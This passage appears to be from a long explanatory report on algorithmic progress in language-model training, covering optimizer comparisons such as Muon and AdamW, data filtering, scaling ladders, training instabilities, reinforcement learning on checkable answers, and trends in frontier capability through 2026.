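Sanderson and colleagues' main real-world example is DeepSeek-V3's saving over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, while Llama took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. They use that 11-fold difference as the top of their range for mixture-of-experts models, but warn that other things differed too. DeepSeek also redesigned the attention mechanism and did part of the arithmetic at lower precision. Lower precision lets a chip do more operations an hour but doesn't reduce the number needed.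 The two companies also used different data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design.

Researchers may still be able to use small experiments to find innovations that work best at scale. If a new method has a steeper scaling curve, a researcher can train several small models, measure the slope and predict the gain, even if the method performs worse than the old one at those sizes. Davidson has made a similar argument. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers could once afford. That reply concerns who can make the discovery and doesn't establish how large an experiment it requires.

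### How much the LSTM comparison can bear

The estimate of total progress depends mostly on the scaling curves for LSTMs and Transformers. The largest Transformer in those experiments was about 14,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. This small scale is less of a concern for the Transformer curve, because another group that also tuned its models carefully found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, in line with the MIT team's 0.093. Far fewer researchers have studied how LSTMs scale.

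The team tested only one LSTM design, a single-layer network based mainly on a strong 2017 recipe. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but deeper networks might still do better at much larger sizes. The team also left out redesigned LSTMs from after 2018. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring what developers gained by abandoning the LSTMs of the time, but not for judging how much of that gain required a Transformer.

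Tuning could matter as much as design. When the researchers switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which matches the Transformer's entire measured gain at a loss of 5.3. The comparison uses LSTMs trained without dropout, but other tuning changes might help as much. Training also traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of a passage. If that limit hurt larger LSTMs more than smaller ones, the gap in slope would look wider than it is.

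Extrapolation then magnifies any such error, as the team's sensitivity test showed. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in every version of that test. It's therefore reasonable to trust the findings that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale and dominates the total much more than the 340-fold figure.

The total also leaves out better data. In a large dataset comparison cited by the MIT team, the best new dataset brought a claimed tenfold gain, though most common web-text datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data has recently contributed more than architecture and training methods. Large gains from data would reduce the two changes' share of all progress, unless those gains also grew with scale.

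Post-training is missing too, and its gains may depend strongly on scale. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so a model that almost never gets one right has little to learn from. Forethought cites research in which small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones. It thinks reinforcement learning probably saves more compute as scale grows, but considers this not established because nobody has published a curve of those savings against training run size.

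## Which gains shrink or vanish at larger scale?

Compute savings from new optimizers and strict data filtering tend to shrink as training runs grow, and some published savings were mostly measurement error. A saving that vanishes before frontier scale can't extend the frontier, however large it was in a small model. But a shrinking gain doesn't always mean the method is bad, since researchers have recovered much of the lost gain from newer optimizers by adjusting the settings for the larger model.

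### Optimizer speedups and model size

The optimizer adjusts the network's weights after each batch of training text. AdamW, for years the standard choice for language models, adjusts each weight separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix and account for the relationships among them. Papers introducing alternatives to AdamW have typically claimed that the new optimizer reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

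Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They trained Transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter). To make the comparison fair, they tuned the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) for every optimizer. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and stopped when no further change did. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best value had shifted with scale, and for the largest models they predicted the best values from a fitted formula.

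They then fitted a curve to AdamW's results at each model size and calculated how many times as many tokens AdamW would need as another optimizer to reach the same loss. Because the models are the same size, this speedup is also the saving in training compute, apart from the optimizer's own calculations, which good software can keep below 10% of each step.

The largest speedup from any optimizer was 1.4-fold, well short of twofold, at 130 million parameters. The gain fell to about 1.3-fold at the middle sizes and 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, Muon no longer improved task performance, averaging 66.98% on ten benchmarks compared with AdamW's 67.15%. Curves fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

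Weak baselines explain much of the difference from earlier claims. Several papers had trained AdamW with GPT-3's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Wen and colleagues found that retuning the learning rate alone could make AdamW twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Other comparisons were unfair because they gave both optimizers the same settings, even though the best settings can differ. The best weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

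The decline from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold is harder to interpret, because poor tuning can also produce such a decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The team adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for each model size using rules based partly on theory. Without the right adjustment, the advantage vanished rapidly as models grew. The paper adds that with a loss exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute.

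Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW but not for Muon. If the formula behind those settings worked less well for Muon, the comparison would understate Muon's advantage.

Some of the same researchers later traced the problem to weight decay (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*). Weight decay indirectly controls how fast a weight matrix changes direction, because it limits the matrix's size, and the same adjustment turns a large matrix less than a small one. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the overall size of each matrix and each adjustment, so the developer sets that speed directly. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon alone was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training.

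In a comparison at 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The 2025 paper predicted that ordinary Muon would fall behind at about this scale. However, the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so better tuning of the Muon run may account for part of the difference.

The forecast for 7 billion parameters deserves little weight in any case. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) finds that fitting a separate curve for each optimizer gives unreliable constants. The paper instead uses the same exponents for all optimizers and multiplies the effective model size and amount of data by a constant specific to each optimizer. This makes the fit much more stable but assumes that an optimizer's saving is the same at every scale, so it can't show whether the saving shrinks.

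### Muon in larger runs

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared the optimizers with much more compute in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained one mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters on 3 trillion tokens and another with 8 billion active parameters on 1 trillion. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, more than 30 times as much as the largest run in the 2025 comparison.

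Both models reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW. The smaller model scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro when trained with Muon and 54.5% with AdamW, but its coding average was the same with either optimizer. The larger model did better in coding with Muon (63.5% vs. 59.0%) but worse in mathematics (80.8% vs. 84.0%).

This is good evidence that Muon still helps at that scale, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves, because the team didn't calculate how long AdamW would have needed to match Muon's performance. The team also matched the size of the two optimizers' adjustments instead of tuning each optimizer separately. For the larger model, only the Muon run started with small batches and gradually enlarged them, which may have contributed to Muon's lead.

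Muon's advantage was clearest with very large batches, which let more chips work at once. Khona and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP stayed stable with up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW got worse. This benefit makes larger runs practical, but it doesn't appear in a count of operations saved.

Several companies now use Muon for their largest models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. These runs show that Muon works at that scale, but there are no matching AdamW runs to show how much compute it saves. Not every developer has switched to Muon. Reflection AI trained a 501-billion-parameter model with AdamC, a close relative of AdamW, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

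Muon may save tokens without saving time, because it does more computation at each step than AdamW. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies models that generate images by gradually removing noise. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at all four sizes from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, which is further evidence that its advantage can last as models grow. But AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports similar results for small language models: Muon did better with equal data, and AdamW did better with equal training time. Muon's own calculations took over half the training time in that study, a far larger share than in well-engineered large runs.

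Muon's lead can also reverse after fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned models that had been pretrained with each optimizer. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better, and larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter. Frontier developers train large models on a great deal of data, so if the pattern continues at their scale, Muon's saving as measured by pretraining loss overstates its value for the finished model.

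### Architecture changes that didn't transfer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested many published changes to the Transformer under the same conditions. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly minor or had been developed in the codebase used for the retest, so the original gains may have depended heavily on implementation details. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale.

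Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's first reasoning model, warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as compute increases. The company also compared two ways of arranging experts in a network. Placing them in every layer, with one expert shared by all tokens, saved about 3% in FLOP compared with placing them in every second layer, but took about 22% longer to reach the same loss on the company's chips. Microsoft AI therefore chose the second arrangement.

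Some gains depend on the model's architecture. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements of the Muon optimizer on ordinary Transformers with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Each refinement helped at both sizes, and using both helped somewhat more. *OmniOpt* also tested them on Gated DeltaNet, which replaces standard attention with a cheaper form. There, one refinement lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 24.26 to 24.02, and the other lowered it to 24.12. Using both also gave 24.12, slightly worse than using the better one alone. A developer who changes architecture may therefore lose part of a saving even without changing scale.

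### Better data for small and large models

In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data saved more compute than better architectures and training methods. Their oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. One of the newest was Ultra-FineWeb, made up of pages that a classifier picked from far larger web scrapes as likely to improve a model.

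Patel and Han give several reasons to expect smaller gains from better data in large models. Useless text takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful text, whereas a large model has capacity to spare and can separate the two during training. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it dozens of times. This problem is acute for frontier developers because they train on up to 100 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to get models that are cheap to run.

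The experiments were too small to show the effects of running out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repetition. A frontier run would exhaust OpenWebText almost immediately. Newer datasets are larger, so their advantage over OpenWebText could grow with scale even as the advantage of strict filtering shrinks.

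Patel and Han base their claim about repetition on *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The three Stanford researchers trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They let the models reread the text many times to find the best loss each dataset could give, regardless of compute. On a 670-million-token sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text, and the loosest, which only required a couple of common English words per page, kept half.

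The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with the most compute. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on it than on any of the five filtered versions, while the 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on four of them. In effect, a strict filter lowers a recipe's loss at first but raises the lowest loss it can reach, because the model runs out of new text.

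The researchers also tested whether model capacity mattered by adding web pages with their words in random order to the training data. The smallest model got worse. A model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss than it had without the scrambled pages, except when they outweighed the original data eight to one, and that run was still improving when the researchers stopped it. Scrambled pages still contain information about which words occur together, and the larger model could apparently use it while still learning normal word order.

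The advantage of filtering training data disappeared with enough compute, but more text raised the compute required. A model with 1 billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on text selected by the RefinedWeb filter, which keeps 13%, after about one pass through 670 million tokens. The crossover took about three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would do better at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put today's largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

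If the estimate is roughly right, filtering should therefore still help at today's frontier. The estimate may be far off, because the ten passes through 10 billion tokens took only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nine orders of magnitude below 10³⁰. Developers should probably loosen their filters long before they abandon them. Reflection AI calculated that standard web filters would have removed 80–88% of the mathematics, code and science pages in its final dataset, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It used separate filters for each subject instead.

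These findings mainly concern loss, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores. Mohri and colleagues cite research in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Filtering might therefore continue to improve task performance at scales where it no longer lowers loss.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, programmers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Because they compete at a single model size and level of performance, they can set records with tricks that help only small models, but not with methods that help only large ones.

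Muon first became known through the speedrun. One version of the contest fixes the model and data and counts training steps. According to Wen and colleagues (2026), AdamW reached the target in 5,625 steps and Muon in 3,325, a 1.7-fold gain. The largest gain in the 2025 comparison was 1.4-fold. The Muon entry was tuned, while the AdamW entry was a single run, so a weak baseline may again explain some of the difference. A version of SOAP with Hyperball has since reached the target in 3,125 steps.

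Muon's central idea has continued to work in large runs, but developers have changed many of the details. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K2, found weight decay important at scale and trained K2 with a modified version of Muon called MuonClip. Khona and colleagues left out Nesterov momentum, a look-ahead step that Muon normally includes, because it brought no improvement. They also went back to AdamW for some of the weights.

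Another large gain in the speedrun came when competitors switched to sparse attention, which they ran quickly with software called FlexAttention. Large models now use sparse attention too. In the models from Reflection AI and Microsoft AI, five of every six attention layers use only the nearest 512 tokens. But Microsoft AI took this design from Google's Gemma 3, so this overlap doesn't show that speedrun competitors can discover methods for large models.

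After the switch to FlexAttention, each new record brought a smaller improvement, and competitors relied more on fine adjustments to software and settings. These adjustments suit one model on one type of chip, so they are probably the least likely to carry over to larger scale.

### Why gains disappear

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | The old method looks worse than it is | AdamW with GPT-3's learning rate | Tune both methods at every size |
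| Overfitting to one scale | Settings or tricks stop suiting the model as it grows | Muon without adjusted weight decay | Test several sizes and adjust the settings |
| Limited capacity | Only small models need the help | Strict filters with a 15-million-parameter model | Disregard very small models |
| Limited data | Long runs repeat the best text too often | A filter that keeps 2% of the web | Repeat data in small tests too |
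| Numerical instability | Harmless fluctuations grow until training fails | SOAP at 8 billion parameters | Test stability in large models |

An untuned baseline can even reverse how a gain appears to change with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a refinement of Muon that weakens weight decay towards the end of training. With the same settings for both versions, the refinement reduced compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each version separately, the factor was only 1.03.

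The small advantage that remained after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte, a measure of loss, as the models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. Over the same range, the advantage without tuning shrank from 0.035 to 0.024. The untuned results therefore overstated the gain and showed it shrinking with scale when it was growing. The models were tiny, and Xin ran the larger two sizes only once per setting, so the growth may not continue.

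Instability is the most dangerous of these problems because it can ruin an entire run. The optimizer SOAP adjusts weights along directions computed from recent gradients, which measure how the loss responds to changes in the weights. The standard version updates these directions only every few steps and ignores the latest gradient. When Khona and colleagues trained a 621-million-parameter model this way with large batches, the loss jumped up and down but eventually settled. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged. They fixed the problem by updating the directions at every step and including the latest gradient. With a further refinement, SOAP did slightly better than Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model. A developer could easily have ignored the unstable loss in the small model because it still finished training successfully.

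### Testing on a ladder of model sizes

Developers guard against these failures by testing each change on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share the same basic design. Microsoft AI and Reflection AI describe nearly the same procedure. They train models of several sizes with both the current recipe and the changed one, then calculate the compute-equivalent gain at each size to see whether it grows, holds steady or shrinks.

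Reflection AI's ladder runs from 0.3 billion to 6 billion active parameters, and the final model, Beam, has 23.4 billion. The company learned little from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. The speedrun's model and all the models in the MIT team's experiments with LSTMs and Transformers are smaller than that. Reflection AI treats differences of less than 5% as noise. It adopts a change if the gain holds across model sizes and the change doesn't hurt stability or performance on tasks. From time to time it combines many proposed changes and trains the next larger model, which shows early whether they interfere with one another.

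If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, compute grows with the square of model size, so Beam takes about 15 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder. This is a far shorter extrapolation than in most published estimates of algorithmic progress. Beam's loss matched the prediction.

Tests on small models also need to reproduce the final run's shortage of data. Beam trained on its code 2.3 times on average and on its science text 2.1 times. A small model with access to the full dataset would never have to repeat anything, so a small, very clean dataset would look best in tests, even though the final run would soon repeat it too often to keep learning much from it. Reflection AI therefore shrinks each source in proportion to the length of the run, so that small models repeat text as often as Beam did.

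Hyperparameters have to change along the ladder too. Tuning them from scratch for the largest model would cost too much, so developers tune small models and predict the best settings for large ones. Reflection AI uses a formula of this kind for the learning rate:

η = c · N^(−a) · D^(−0.32) · B^0.5

N is the number of active parameters (excluding those that represent the vocabulary), D is the number of training tokens, and B is the batch size. The company took the exponents for D and B from earlier research and estimated c and a by tuning small models.

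Such predictions can still be wrong. When Xin used the two smallest models to predict the best settings for the third, the predicted settings were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. This error raised the loss by about a quarter to two-fifths of the refinement's real advantage. Wen and colleagues (2026) report that Hyperball makes prediction easier. With it, the best learning rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 across networks of very different depths, compared with three to four for ordinary AdamW and Muon.

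A ladder can also give misleading results if its models train on too few tokens per parameter, because the best method can change with that ratio. Microsoft AI runs most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter but typically trains its main models at 500 to 1,000. In the 2025 optimizer comparison, Muon was best at low ratios, but SOAP overtook it at eight or more times the Chinchilla amount of data.

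Predictions of loss can still hold up well in longer runs. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a curve fitted to short runs predicted the loss of much longer ones, at about 130 tokens per parameter, to within about 1%. That is accurate for a loss forecast but too coarse to measure a modest compute saving. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, a 1% error in loss corresponds to about 20% in compute, twice Muon's measured advantage at 1.2 billion parameters. Training both recipes at the same size avoids some of this error, so the comparison at the largest size in the ladder matters most.

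The measured gain also depends on the test text. When Microsoft AI increased the number of experts per layer from 256 to 1,024, the compute saving was 1.35-fold on its weighted average, but 1.41-fold on general-knowledge text and only 1.13-fold on multilingual text. In *ArchSpace*, the settings with the lowest loss did not have the best task scores, though every run finished within 1% of the lowest loss.

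## Can an innovation raise the ceiling without saving compute?

An innovation can raise the ceiling without saving compute. Some innovations save almost no compute in small models but let developers train large models that would otherwise fail. Others teach a model things it might never have learned from more pretraining. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers seems to do this. Compute-equivalent gains can miss or mismeasure both kinds of progress, so a forecaster who relies on them can underestimate the frontier as well as overestimate it.

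Patel and Han found only a 3.7-fold gain from better architectures and training methods in their experiments, but they think these improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. They compare a modern training recipe to a container ship, which may be no faster than a sailboat but carries far more.

### How large networks fail

After each batch of text, the training software calculates the gradient, starting at the last layer and working backwards. Every layer multiplies the gradient by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, a gradient that passes through 100 layers shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and the early layers barely learn. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold and the weights change erratically. These problems are called vanishing and exploding gradients. With ten layers, the same factors would shrink the gradient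 to 0.35 of its original size or grow it 2.6-fold, and training usually still works.

Initialization, the choice of random starting weights, sets this factor at the beginning of training. When a unit adds up n inputs, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to n, so developers make the variance of the weights proportional to 1/n. If a developer widened a network from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs per unit but kept the old variance for the weights, each layer would make the signal about 3.2 times larger, and ten layers would make it 100,000 times larger.

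Good initialization doesn't last, because training changes the weights. Residual connections give more lasting protection. Each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

x′ = x + F(x)

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what the block computes. During backpropagation, the gradient passes through the addition unchanged, so it can reach the early layers without going through a hundred multiplications. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) that this postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. The blocks' outputs tend to point in similar directions, so their running sum keeps growing. Each later block therefore changes the sum by a smaller proportion, and beyond some depth extra layers add little.

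The placement of normalization matters for the same reason. Normalization rescales a layer's values to a standard size. The original Transformer rescaled the sum x + F(x), so the gradient had to pass through every rescaling on its way back. Newer Transformers rescale only the copy of x that enters the block and leave the direct path alone. This change gave a 1.87-fold saving in the MIT team's small model. In a very deep network, the older placement can make training fail, in which case there is no old result from which to calculate a saving.

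Large runs can also exceed the limits of the chips. Attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens in a passage. A passage of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, while one of 100,000 tokens has ten billion. Storing ten billion scores at two bytes each takes 20 gigabytes, a quarter of the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip, and a single layer does many of these attention calculations. Moving the scores in and out of memory can also take longer than the arithmetic.

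FlashAttention processes the scores in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. The result is the same apart from rounding. It does slightly more arithmetic because it recalculates some scores during the backward pass, so it saves no compute when measured by operation count. The University of Chicago team's published gains for a model with 50 million parameters imply a factor of about 1.06 for FlashAttention, which is probably noise.

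### A change that a small test would miss

Query-key normalization is an example of an innovation that can raise the ceiling without saving compute. To set how much one token influences another, attention multiplies two lists of numbers, a query and a key, item by item and adds up the products. It then applies the exponential function to these scores to turn them into shares. If two tokens' scores are 2 apart, one share is about 7 times the other, and if they are 20 apart, it is almost 500 million times the other.

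Larger models sum more products to compute each attention score, which spreads the scores out, and training tends to push them further apart. Eventually one token gets nearly all the attention and the other tokens' shares become too small for the chip's low-precision arithmetic, which can make the loss spike. Query-key normalization prevents this by rescaling queries and keys before comparing them. According to Millidge, it has little effect on pretraining loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones.

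Suppose models trained with and without this change perform equally well up to 10²⁴ FLOP, but training without it fails above that. The compute-equivalent gain is then 1 up to 10²⁴ FLOP and undefined beyond. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP could do no better than a 10²⁴ FLOP run without the change. The change lets the developer use the full budget, which lowers the reducible loss by about 30%, assuming the Chinchilla exponent.

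The standard version of the optimizer SOAP failed in much the same way, since training diverged only in the larger model.

### Is architecture research mostly about removing limits?

Millidge argues that the main purpose of a new architecture is to remove whatever would stop a larger model from improving, and that a lower loss at fixed compute is often a by-product. Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists five requirements for performance to improve predictably with compute: a training objective that models can't game, data with ever rarer patterns to learn, a stable and flexible architecture, a good optimizer, and reliable infrastructure.

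The Transformer is Millidge's main example. Attention removed the LSTM's fixed-size memory and the problem of gradients that faded over long texts. Residual connections then allowed more layers. As models grew, the next obstacles were the compute needed for long texts and memory speed, and Millidge expects the capacity of the residual path to become another.

The measured gains support part of this argument, because most of the MIT team's total came from two changes whose value grows with scale. One of them, the Chinchilla correction, removed a shortage of data that would have limited large models, although it is not an architecture.

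However, the Transformer also reduced the compute needed nearly eightfold in small experiments, so an efficiency test would have detected it. Mixture-of-experts models also save compute, though Millidge includes them because they have allowed models to grow to about 10 trillion parameters, while the largest dense models have hundreds of billions. In these cases, the same improvement both removes a limit and saves compute.

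Millidge concedes in a footnote that bottlenecks are rarely absolute limits. They start as small inefficiencies and compound with scale. If so, a developer who tests several model sizes should be able to detect most of them early, because fixing them saves more compute as models get larger. The exceptions are sudden failures, such as numerical instability or running out of memory.

Other innovations on Millidge's list mainly help once a model is trained. Grouped-query attention, a relative of multi-query attention, saves memory while a model generates text. Millidge credits it and related methods with increasing the length of text models can handle from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Pretraining loss on short passages can't measure that improvement. Grouped-query attention still matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous amounts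 of text.

Millidge's essay is a practitioner's argument and reports no experiments. It is also easy, in hindsight, to describe any successful innovation as removing a bottleneck. A stricter test would be to remove one component from a modern training recipe and train at a large scale to see whether the run fails or only needs more compute. Until companies publish such tests, the argument is convincing for stability and memory, but less convincing for architecture research as a whole.

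### Learning from correct answers

Reasoning models came from a different kind of training. A developer gives a pretrained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a piece of code with tests. The model makes several attempts, and training raises the probability of whatever it wrote in the successful ones. The mathematics shows why some attempts have to succeed. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, then on average

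∇p = p × (average of ∇log π over correct attempts)

When a model is trained on its own correct answers, the average update to its weights is proportional to its success rate, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing from them. With 16 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, and at one in a million it is 0.002%.

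Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore depend on each other. A better base model may solve only a few more problems by itself, but it makes many more problems usable for reinforcement learning. Developers can also raise p by starting with easier problems, giving partial credit or first training the model on worked solutions.

There is some evidence that larger models benefit more. According to Forethought, small models trained this way level off lower and fail to learn the required diversity of behaviour. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more, and that many post-training methods work only above a certain model size.

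Reinforcement learning also still helps very large models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further training of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. The extra training added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, it raised the score from 21.5% to 27.3%, about half of Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8%. This result comes from one base model, so it doesn't show how the gain varies with model size.

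Researchers have a clean function from compute to gain for pretraining methods, but not for reinforcement learning. In a pretraining experiment, they can vary the compute and measure the loss on the same text each time. Reinforcement learning comes after choices about data, pretraining and intermediate stages, all of which affect the result. Its measured gain also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. Forethought adds that reinforcement learning is probably most valuable for teaching skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and that nobody has publicly proposed a clear way to measure those skills. Pretraining loss doesn't measure them either, as the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 showed.

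### Post-training measured in pretraining compute

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues tried to express post-training improvements as compute-equivalent gains. They ran no experiments and could often give only a lower limit for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

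Most of the improvements required less than 1% of the original training compute, but their value varied greatly between tasks. Training OpenAI's InstructGPT with human feedback produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions, but none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues warned that a fivefold gain on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times more training compute, which tends to help with everything.

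Pretraining alone may never match InstructGPT, however much compute it uses, because a model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, a likely continuation is another question, as on an exam sheet. A larger model would imitate exam sheets better without necessarily answering the question. The lower limit of 3,900 is consistent with a true multiplier of 5,000 or an infinite one.

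For difficult mathematics, enough pretraining might match reinforcement learning, but the amount needed could be impractically large. Millidge argues that models learn common patterns in their data first, and that the web contains far more gossip and forum posts than original proofs. More pretraining on web text should therefore improve a model's ability to solve new mathematical problems, but very slowly. The compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning would then be enormous, mostly because performance improves so little with additional pretraining compute.

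DeepSeek's R1 is a more ordinary case. DeepSeek made R1, its first major reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model behind V3. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of data, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much more pretraining compute would produce the same 6.6-point gain. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10.1 points, and at that rate the gain would take about four times as much compute. The increase from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5 points, which raises the estimate to nearly 30 times as much.

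Neither figure is reliable because the scores have wide error margins, but R1 is the same model in both calculations. The unit still helps a developer decide whether to spend on post-training or on a larger pretraining run. The 6.6 points are more informative than either multiplier for forecasting the frontier.

### The 2024 speed-up

The release of reasoning models roughly coincided with faster progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a person, and tracks the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the first speed-up and one month before the second.

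A more thorough analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on each of four measures and checked how well the curves predicted later models' results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described three of the measures: the capabilities index, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

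The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no speed-up. The benchmark asks models to write machine-learning code, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but also notes that the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, so progress may have sped up less in other areas. But WeirdML also tests programming, so checkable answers alone can't explain the difference.

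The extra compute models used for each answer probably contributed too. Some of the speed-up could be temporary. While reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%, but once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. The frontier on Epoch AI's index kept rising at the faster pace into mid-2026, so there is little sign of a slowdown so far.

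In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, broke the trend down by laboratory. The 2024 speed-up turned out to be OpenAI's, which moved the whole frontier because OpenAI then led it. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier pace until late 2025, then sped up too. According to nostalgebraist, each company's pace roughly doubled once, at different times. Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern when one simply compares the first and last models of each period:

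| Developer | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 to 6 points a year, from GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 16 points a year, from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | 12 points a year, from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 22 points a year, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |

OpenAI's earlier pace is uncertain because two versions of GPT-4 have quite different scores. Anthropic's later pace is 22 points a year if the period ends with Fable 5, but 16 if it ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier.

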